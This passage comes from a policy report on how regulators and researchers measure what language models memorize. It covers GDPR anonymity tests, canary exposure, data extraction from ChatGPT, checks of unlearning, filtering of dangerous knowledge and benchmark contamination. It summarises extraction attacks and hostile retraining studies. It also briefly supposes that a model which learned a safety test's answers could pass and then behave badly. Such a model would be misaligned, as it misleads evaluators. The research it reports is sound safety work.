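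The distinction between memorization and inference also matters less under the EDPB's approach than in copyright. The EDPB counts inaccurate statistical inferences about people as personal data, and asks for evidence that a model's outputs do not relate to people in the training data. Read literally, these criteria could cover a correct guess about someone whose details the model never memorized.

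If a model fails the anonymity test, the GDPR applies to it, but the developer can still use it lawfully with a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The EDPB considers that when a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect the model's later use. If personal data remains, a company that deploys someone else's model should check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?*, this check is likely to take considerable effort.

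### France's guidance on testing

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) asks developers to first look for warning signs, including names and exact dates of birth in the data, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and training without differential privacy. In most cases they must then attack their own model, starting with the easiest methods.

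In one of the CNIL's examples, a hospital trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports with patients' names replaced. Simple queries to the model reveal personal data from the public text. The hospital may stop there and treat all the training data, including the medical reports, as easy to extract. Or it may try harder attacks to find out whether the reports are better protected, which would affect the safeguards it needs.

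The CNIL accepts training data extracted by a quick test as proof of memorization, but it does not treat a failure to extract any as proof that the model has memorized nothing. The CNIL also says a product can fall outside the GDPR even if the GDPR covers the model inside it, provided that users cannot access the model and that measures such as output filters make extraction sufficiently unlikely. The developer must always support a claim that the product is exempt with attack tests on the product.

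Neither the EDPB nor the CNIL has defined "insignificant" numerically, and developers have no standard set of tests. CNIL's *PANAME* describes a plan by the CNIL and three French partners to spend 18 months building a shared software library for such tests.

### California's definition

California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to provide that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats". Francis, Do and Gray write in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that these formats include AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

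A draft considered by the California Senate Judiciary Committee had instead named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". Under the final wording, an output could show that a system falls within the definition without showing where the information came from. For example, a chatbot that searches the web is capable of outputting someone's address even if its weights contain no trace of that person. Finding out what the developer has to delete would still require testing the weights.

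The technology industry group CCIA (2024) asked the governor to veto the bill, calling this wording "inaccurate and misleading" and objecting that the bill never defined an AI system. The law is also narrower than the GDPR because it does not count publicly available information as personal information. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2024), noted this exclusion while the bill was pending. The exclusion matters because much of what models learn about people comes from public web pages.

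### Developments in 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, one change would have narrowed Article 4(1) of the GDPR, so that data would not necessarily be personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. This might have helped a company argue that a model is not personal data in its hands because the company has no realistic means of extracting anything from it.

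The member states rejected that change. Their negotiating position, agreed on 21 October 2026, keeps the existing definition, adds safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training and clarifies the legal basis for such training. However, noyb's *AI* (2026), published by the campaign group, describes the AI provisions as "massive loopholes". The European Parliament had not yet settled its position when the member states reached theirs, so the EDPB's test still rests on the same definition as in 2024.

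Court rulings have not settled the matter either. In March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority had imposed on OpenAI for several GDPR violations, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports. The Munich rulings on song lyrics and melodies concern copyright, but people seeking erasure of their data could use the same reasoning, that a model contains whatever simple prompts can extract from it.

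Germany's federal data protection authority consulted experts and organisations in summer 2025. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) summarises the 30 submissions. One sixth said that language models are never anonymous, one sixth said that they always are, and two thirds wanted a risk-based assessment. Of the views expressed on extraction, 37% were that the risk is real or high and 27% that it is low. More than half of the submissions came from business, so these figures reflect the opinions of interested parties and do not measure the risk itself.

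### Why copyright measurements transfer badly

*The Model's Language Matters* (2025) notes that researchers define memorization differently for copyrighted text and for personal information. The standard extraction test looks for a match of 50 consecutive tokens, but a telephone number or a diagnosis takes up only a few, so a model could disclose thousands of home addresses without producing a match of that length.

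Even a short output can be strong evidence of memorization if it is hard to guess. If a model completes a person's name with the right seven-digit number, the match is unlikely to be chance, because there are ten million possibilities. A diagnosis is much easier to guess. If one adult in ten has diabetes, a model that attributes diabetes to every adult will be correct for one in ten, even if it contains no information about any of them.

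Coverage is even less suitable, because information about a person has no fixed total from which to calculate a percentage. One sentence about a criminal conviction may be the only one that matters. A low frequency is also less reassuring for personal data. If a chatbot reproduces a page of a novel once in 10,000 conversations, it will hardly affect sales, but if it reveals the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, one disclosure to the wrong person can put that person in danger.

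Exact wording also matters less. A chatbot that paraphrases a diagnosis discloses it as fully as one that quotes it, and Germany's federal authority deliberately included paraphrases when it asked about memorization. Showing that a record was in the training data can itself be harmful. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the data learns that the neighbour was a cancer patient.

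A model can also state something true about a person without having stored it, by inferring it from a name, a profession or the user's own prompt. Wei and colleagues included chats by invented people in *Hubble* partly for this reason. In early experiments, even small models trained on chat histories had indirectly revealed the speakers' personal characteristics.

False statements about a person can raise the same legal issues. In March 2025, noyb complained that ChatGPT had falsely said a Norwegian man murdered two of his children, alongside real details of his life. Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* reports that Ireland's data protection authority is now handling the complaint. The murders cannot have been memorized facts, so no extraction test would have predicted the harm.

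### Planted secrets and the exposure metric

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty with guessing by planting their own secrets. A developer inserts a *canary*, an invented text containing a random secret, into the training data. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a way to score canaries in *The Secret Sharer* (2019).

Suppose a developer inserts the sentence "Lena Brandt's extension is 4817", having drawn the four digits at random. After training, the developer computes the probability of the sentence with each of the 10,000 possible extensions and ranks them from most to least probable. The *exposure* of the secret $s$ is

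$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2|R|-\log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of possible secrets and $\text{rank}(s)$ is the position of the real one. The unit is the bit, so each additional bit means the secret ranks twice as high.

| Rank of 4817 | Exposure | Chance of ranking at least this high without memorization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 bits | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10.0 bits | 0.1% |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 1% |
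| 5,000 | 1.0 bit | 50% |

The last column follows from the random draw. If the model has learned nothing about the extension, 4817 is equally likely to have any rank, so the other 9,999 numbers are ideal controls. Longer secrets have too many possible values to check them all (a nine-digit number has a billion), so Carlini and colleagues estimated the rank from a sample.

A secret can have high exposure and still be unlikely to appear in the model's output. If the model gives the secret extension, 4817, a probability of 0.02% and every other extension about 0.01%, the secret has the highest possible exposure, but a user who asks for the extension will get the right answer only about once in 5,000 tries. To estimate how likely a user is to see the secret, the developer also needs the generation probability.

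In the same study, the researchers trained a model on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, looked for ten real credit card and social security numbers, and fully extracted three. The experiment shows that measuring exposure can reveal real leaks, but the model was tiny by current standards, so the result doesn't show how often today's models leak.

Canaries also have to be inserted into the training data before training, so they cannot be used to test models that already exist. Their results hold for secrets of the same format, inserted equally often and at a similar stage of training, but real personal data appears in many formats and in an unknown number of copies.

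### Measurements on real people

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, applied a similar ranking to real people, to help developers determine what an erasure request should cover. Its dataset, WikiMem, has more than 5,000 sentences about 243 kinds of facts taken from Wikidata, a public database. For each fact, the test compares how strongly a model predicts the true answer with how strongly it predicts false ones, using several phrasings of the prompt. Staufer tested 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion weights on 200 people. Associations between people and facts about them were stronger in larger models and for people with a greater presence on the web.

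These rankings are weaker evidence of storage than those for canaries, because nobody assigns birthplaces at random. A model might rank Warsaw above most other cities for someone with a Polish surname without having read anything about that person. To rule this out, a tester would need to compare the true birthplace with false ones that are just as plausible for the same name. Still, the method gives a result for a particular person, which average leakage rates cannot do.

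A team led by Google DeepMind extracted training data from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023 and measured how much of it was personal. The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for names, addresses, telephone numbers and similar details, then checked whether these appeared in a large collection of web text. They found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% had details that matched the web text. The researchers treated the details in the rest as invented, but some may have been real because the collection was incomplete. The prompts were designed to bring out training data, so ordinary users would have seen far less personal information.

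Fine-tuning on confidential records is a separate risk. Nils Lukas and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, health care texts and emails. The models leaked about 3% of the personal details even when differential privacy was applied to each sentence. A developer that cites differential privacy should state what it protects, because protection applied to each sentence may not be enough for a person who appears in many sentences.

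### Presence and near-absence

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to show that the model contains almost no personal data, whereas a rightholder who claims that a model contains a novel has to show that some of the novel is in it.

| | Rightholder's claim that a model contains a work | Developer's claim that a model is anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Proof that protected text is in the weights | Proof that the likelihood of obtaining personal data is insignificant for every person in the training data |
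| One clear extraction | Can establish the claim | Can defeat the claim |
| One failed extraction | Leaves the claim unproved | Supports the claim only against the method used |
| Error that a test must limit | False positives | False negatives |

The burden comes from the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. If an authority cannot confirm that a developer took effective measures to make its model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the authority may treat the developer as having failed this duty, so the authority does not have to extract anyone's data first.

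A matched comparison can't support a claim of anonymity because it doesn't limit false negatives, and a developer could get a cleaner result by raising the threshold. The EDPB similarly says that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks the test covered.

Random samples have the same weakness here as in a regulator's test of books. If a developer attacks its model using the names of 3,000 people chosen at random from training data that covers 50 million, and obtains nothing, the same attack could still succeed for almost 50,000 of the 50 million, at 95% confidence. The CNIL warns that models tend to memorize rare records first. A random sample will contain few of those records.

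A model's small size relative to its training data is also little assurance that it contains no personal data. The EDPB lists the ratio of training data to parameters among the things a developer should document, but a ten-digit telephone number takes only about 33 bits to store. At the estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights would have room for about 7.6 billion telephone numbers without names, nearly one for every person on Earth.

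Canaries can provide part of the missing evidence. Suppose a developer plants 1,000 four-digit secrets in the training data, and the model ranks 200 of them as the most likely of the 10,000 possible values, which would almost never happen by chance. If ordinary prompting brings out only 20 of those 200, it misses 90% of the secrets that the model is known to have memorized. A regulator would then know that finding nothing through prompting alone is weak evidence that the model has memorized nothing. If the ranks instead look random, the developer has evidence that planted secrets of this kind leave little trace on average, but no guarantee about any particular person's data.

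When a person asks for erasure, the developer has to find out whether the model holds anything about them, and the chatbot's own answer may be made up. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* notes that people can supply additional information to help a developer identify them. In the German consultation, 76% of the views on these rights favoured measures around the model, such as output filters, and only 4% considered unlearning usable.

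Better extraction methods can also show that a model is not anonymous years after its developer concluded that it was. The CNIL therefore recommends repeating the analysis regularly. If someone extracts personal data, the developer may have to notify the authority within 72 hours. A developer that tested properly and could not have foreseen the new method is not necessarily at fault, but in serious cases the CNIL can require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

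## Rules about removed knowledge, dangerous knowledge and test scores

An authority that orders a developer to erase someone's data from a model needs a way to check whether the data is gone. Rules on dangerous knowledge and rules that depend on capability tests need different checks, because a model can do much more than repeat the texts it has memorized.

### Ways to remove data from a model

Deleting a record from a database is simple because the record has a location. A training passage has none, since training spreads its effect across many weights that other passages also changed. Since about 2016, researchers have worked on *machine unlearning*, at first to let developers honour erasure requests without training a model again from the start. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that the term now covers two aims: removing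 the influence of training data from the weights, and suppressing certain content in the output. Developers have four main options:

- They can retrain the model from scratch without the data, which researchers often call the "gold standard".
- They can organize training in advance so that a deletion requires less retraining. For example, they can split the data among several smaller models, combine the predictions, and later retrain only the model that used the deleted record. This does not help with a model they have already trained as a single unit.
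- They can adjust the existing weights and prove mathematically that the result is close to a retrained model. The proofs depend on theoretical assumptions, and nearly all of these methods are for classifiers.
- They can make the unwanted output less likely, through further training or with a filter around the model. Most unlearning methods for models that generate text or images do this.

Suppressing a model's output does not delete the underlying information, which can remain in the weights. A company may even have to keep the information to suppress it, since a filter that blocks someone's address has to recognise the address. Suppression may still be enough if the law covers only what users see.

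Removing data does not guarantee clean output either. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data had no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse but included visitors' photographs from places such as Disney World, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey. To prevent this, its developers would have to decide how much else to remove, perhaps including other cartoon mice. A person's erasure request raises the same difficulty if they also appear in the background of other people's photographs.

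### Testing whether the data is gone

A model that has unlearned some data should behave as if it had never trained on that data, though it may still know something about the subject. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers name a reference model, ideally one retrained without the data, and judge success by how closely the unlearned model matches it. The comparison should cover both the facts in the data and the abilities the model derived from it.

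In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 measures distinguish models trained on particular facts from models that were not. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and trained 30 models on the facts in question and 30 on similar material without those facts. A simple count of overlapping words had an AUC of 0.79, while a measure that compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers reached 0.95.

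Three of the four membership inference tests separated the groups well, with an AUC above 0.9, but all four were too unstable to be reliable. A model that seemed to have forgotten the facts could give a different result after the researchers stored its weights less precisely, even though this cannot have taught it anything. The most reliable measure overall was *extraction strength*, which depends on how much of the correct answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest.

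A model can score too high on forgetting. On a scale where 1 means no sign of the facts, a model that had never seen them scored 0.31, because some answers are easy to guess. One unlearning method produced a model that scored 0.97. Unlike a model that had never seen the facts, it gave unusually bad answers, which could reveal what someone had tried to remove. Dorna and colleagues also found that the ranking of unlearning methods depended heavily on how they combined the scores.

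### Repeated questions and lucky guesses

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, so they see only one answer to each question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, sampled 200 answers instead and estimated how often at least one of $k$ answers would reveal the fact. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers reveal it, the estimate is

$$\text{leak@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

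The fraction is the chance that none of $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ reveals the fact. If 2 of 200 answers reveal it, the estimated chance that at least one drawn answer does is 1% for a single answer and 87% for 128 answers.

The table shows average results from Reisizadeh and colleagues for questions about the invented authors. NPO and BLUR-NPO are existing unlearning methods, and RULE is the researchers' own.

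| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| Unlearned with RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The second row weakens that conclusion, because a model that never trained on the facts still got 62.2% of them right at least once in 128 answers. NPO scored about 12 percentage points above this baseline, which could mean the model retained some of the facts, but BLUR-NPO scored below it. RULE scored so far below the baseline that the model must have been avoiding answers it could otherwise have guessed.

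In one of the study's examples, a news article reported that bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, would be renumbered 669. The model retrained without the article also guessed 669 in at least one of 64 answers. A tester without that model for comparison might have taken the answer as proof that the article was still in the weights.

Even a retrained model is an imperfect reference, because training involves chance. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) retrained its reference models several times without the facts in question. For nine facts in ten, the loss differed between versions by at most 0.93. For a single token, a difference of 0.93 would mean that one version gave it about 2.5 times the probability another did. An expert who relied on one retrained model could mistake a difference of that size for a trace of the deleted data.

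These experiments mostly use facts that researchers added to a finished model, and such facts may be easier to remove than text from the original training. *Hubble*, by Wei and colleagues, tested three unlearning methods on passages that a model with 8 billion weights had seen during its main training. No method both made the model perform like one that had never seen the passages and preserved the rest of its knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that current benchmarks can show that unlearning has failed but cannot certify that it has succeeded.

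Wrongly certifying that the data is gone is the serious error for the person who asked for deletion. The developer is harmed more when a tester mistakes a model's lucky guess for stored data, since the remedy could be a new training run. Memorization is the right thing to measure if the rule concerns what the weights contain. If the complaint is that the developer never had permission to use the data, the developer's training records are better evidence.

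### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators can avoid the verification problem by ordering a company to delete the whole model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first did this in 2019 in its case against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the order covered algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data collected illegally from Facebook users. In 2021, the FTC gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to delete any models it had developed even partly with illegally obtained user data.

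Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* explains that the FTC orders companies to delete models because a model is a product of its data, and a company that deleted only the data would keep what it had gained. No one has to test what the model retained. A model could fall within such an order under the words "in part" even if it had memorized nothing.

The same rule would be much harsher for a general-purpose language model, where the unlawful data might be a tiny fraction of the total. Bogen and colleagues consider it an extreme reading of the European right to erasure to delete an entire model at one person's request. The FTC may also be losing interest in the remedy. According to Law360, Commissioner Mark Meador said people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained open.

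Memorization matters more when the legal basis is a copy in the weights. US copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, but a rightholder who wanted a model destroyed on that basis would first have to persuade the court that the model is an infringing copy. The first Munich ruling on song lyrics was narrower and ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing nine lyrics in its model. Further training might stop the model from producing the lyrics, but a court would then have to decide whether text that nobody can extract is still a reproduction.

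An order to retrain is expensive to follow, but the company keeps the rest of its product, and an auditor can check compliance against the new training records. Neither retraining nor destruction affects copies of the old model that the public has already downloaded.

### Why leaving out hazardous documents is not enough

Rules on dangerous knowledge concern what a model can help someone do. Companies' safety frameworks often describe the risk in terms of both the model and the user, for example whether the model would give a person with basic training new abilities. A model could recite a hazardous document without being able to help anyone use it, or give dangerous help without having memorized any text on the subject.

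Developers can leave hazardous documents out of the training data, but a model can still combine information from documents that look harmless separately. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this with harmless facts. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training document contained that fact. GPT-4 was better at such tasks than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes this kind of inference as finding a common pattern in observations scattered across the training data.

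A model can also learn from small fragments. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents, some of which contained a few words of French. A filter that removed only French documents would have missed those words.

Bogen and colleagues add that ordinary school science overlaps with knowledge that has dangerous uses. A filter broad enough to remove every relevant principle would also remove much of what makes a model useful to students, doctors and researchers.

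### What filtering achieves

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of filtering in language models. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and others on data filtered to remove documents about biology that could be misused. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Because the models were otherwise alike, the researchers could attribute differences in the models' knowledge to the filtering.

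The researchers used questions about related but harmless facts to avoid measuring dangerous abilities directly. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer got 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the researchers removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately so that a model could not compare the options.

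On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall. They also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models given safeguards only after training. But they could still use relevant information when it appeared in the prompt, so a filtered model with access to a search engine may have the knowledge in practice. Anyone with the same search engine could find the information without the model, although the model might help them understand it.

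Rathi and Radford tested filtering of training data using medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. They tried to remove it while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. The largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect in larger models, which is encouraging, but even the largest was far smaller than today's commercial models.

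Filtering may be less durable in specialised models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that analyse proteins instead of text. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. On one viral prediction task, filtered models gained only 36% as much from increased size as unfiltered ones did, compared with 99% on the non-viral version. But a modest amount of further training restored the lost performance, so the researchers call filtering moderately effective but not durable.

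The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering can limit some unwanted capabilities and seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. It also warns about cost, filtering mistakes and lower data quality. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), researchers still do not know whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from documents that pass a filter.

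Rathi and Radford say that most leading laboratories already use a basic form of filtering, and the developers of two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left out viral data as a safeguard. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. A regulator that accepted filtering as a safeguard would need those details and tests of the finished model.

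The serious error is to declare that a model lacks a dangerous ability when it has it, particularly if the developer then publishes the weights and cannot recall them. Removing too much knowledge also does harm, mainly to people who need the model for medicine or biology. A memorization test cannot detect either error. Evaluators need to find out what the model can do, including when a user gives it documents or tools, and how much this adds to what the user could already do.

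### Test answers in the training data

Developers, customers and regulators compare models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with known answers. If the tasks and answers are on the web, they can end up in the training data, a problem called *contamination*. A model can then repeat an answer from that data, and its score overstates how well it would do on new tasks.

The best check is to compare a model's scores on the original test with its scores on new, matched questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, in difficulty and number of steps. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many leading models showed little difference. Models that gave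 the original problems a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was moderate.

That moderate relationship is a reason to measure the gap directly. Memorizing a problem does not inflate a model's score if the model could have solved it anyway, and an exact-match test would miss a reworded solution that a model may have learned from. Chance alone could also produce a gap of about 3 points with sets of this size, for a model that solves 80% of the problems in each.

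### Why OpenAI retired a coding benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had released the benchmark in August 2024, and it had become a standard measure of programming ability. The benchmark has 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each one, a model receives the code and a description of the problem, and its fix counts only if it passes tests that the model cannot see.

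OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the leading models it checked, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting with a particular name, which the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

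Many of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests rejected correct solutions that differed in detail from the original fix. A model that could solve none of these 82 problems would score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so part of any further gain could come from remembering what the faulty tests required.

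OpenAI has strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but the evidence does not show how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI did not write matched new problems. It also tested less capable versions of the models, to exclude reasoning models, so the size of the effect could be different for the models at the top of the ranking.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which its check found fewer and milder cases of contamination. In a later audit, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too. Keeping the questions private can reduce contamination, but the answers still need to be reliable.

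### Rules that act on test results

OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous programming as part of its Preparedness Framework, which guides its decisions about safeguards and releases. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and lists benchmarks among the ways to assess them. A misleading score could lead to the wrong decision in either case.

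Which error is worse depends on what the test measures. If a model has memorized the answers to a test of dangerous abilities, it may look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add safeguards it does not need. A faulty test that rejects correct answers can keep a capable model below the threshold for safeguards, which is usually the worse mistake. For a test of safe behaviour, contamination is the greater danger, because a model that has learned the expected answers can pass and still behave badly in situations the test does not cover.

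An extraction test can show that a model has seen a benchmark, which is a good reason to distrust its score. The test cannot correct the score, because it does not show how the model would have done without seeing the benchmark. A rule that depends on benchmark scores should therefore require new questions, checked by experts and kept out of the training data, and an estimate of how much the score could vary by chance.
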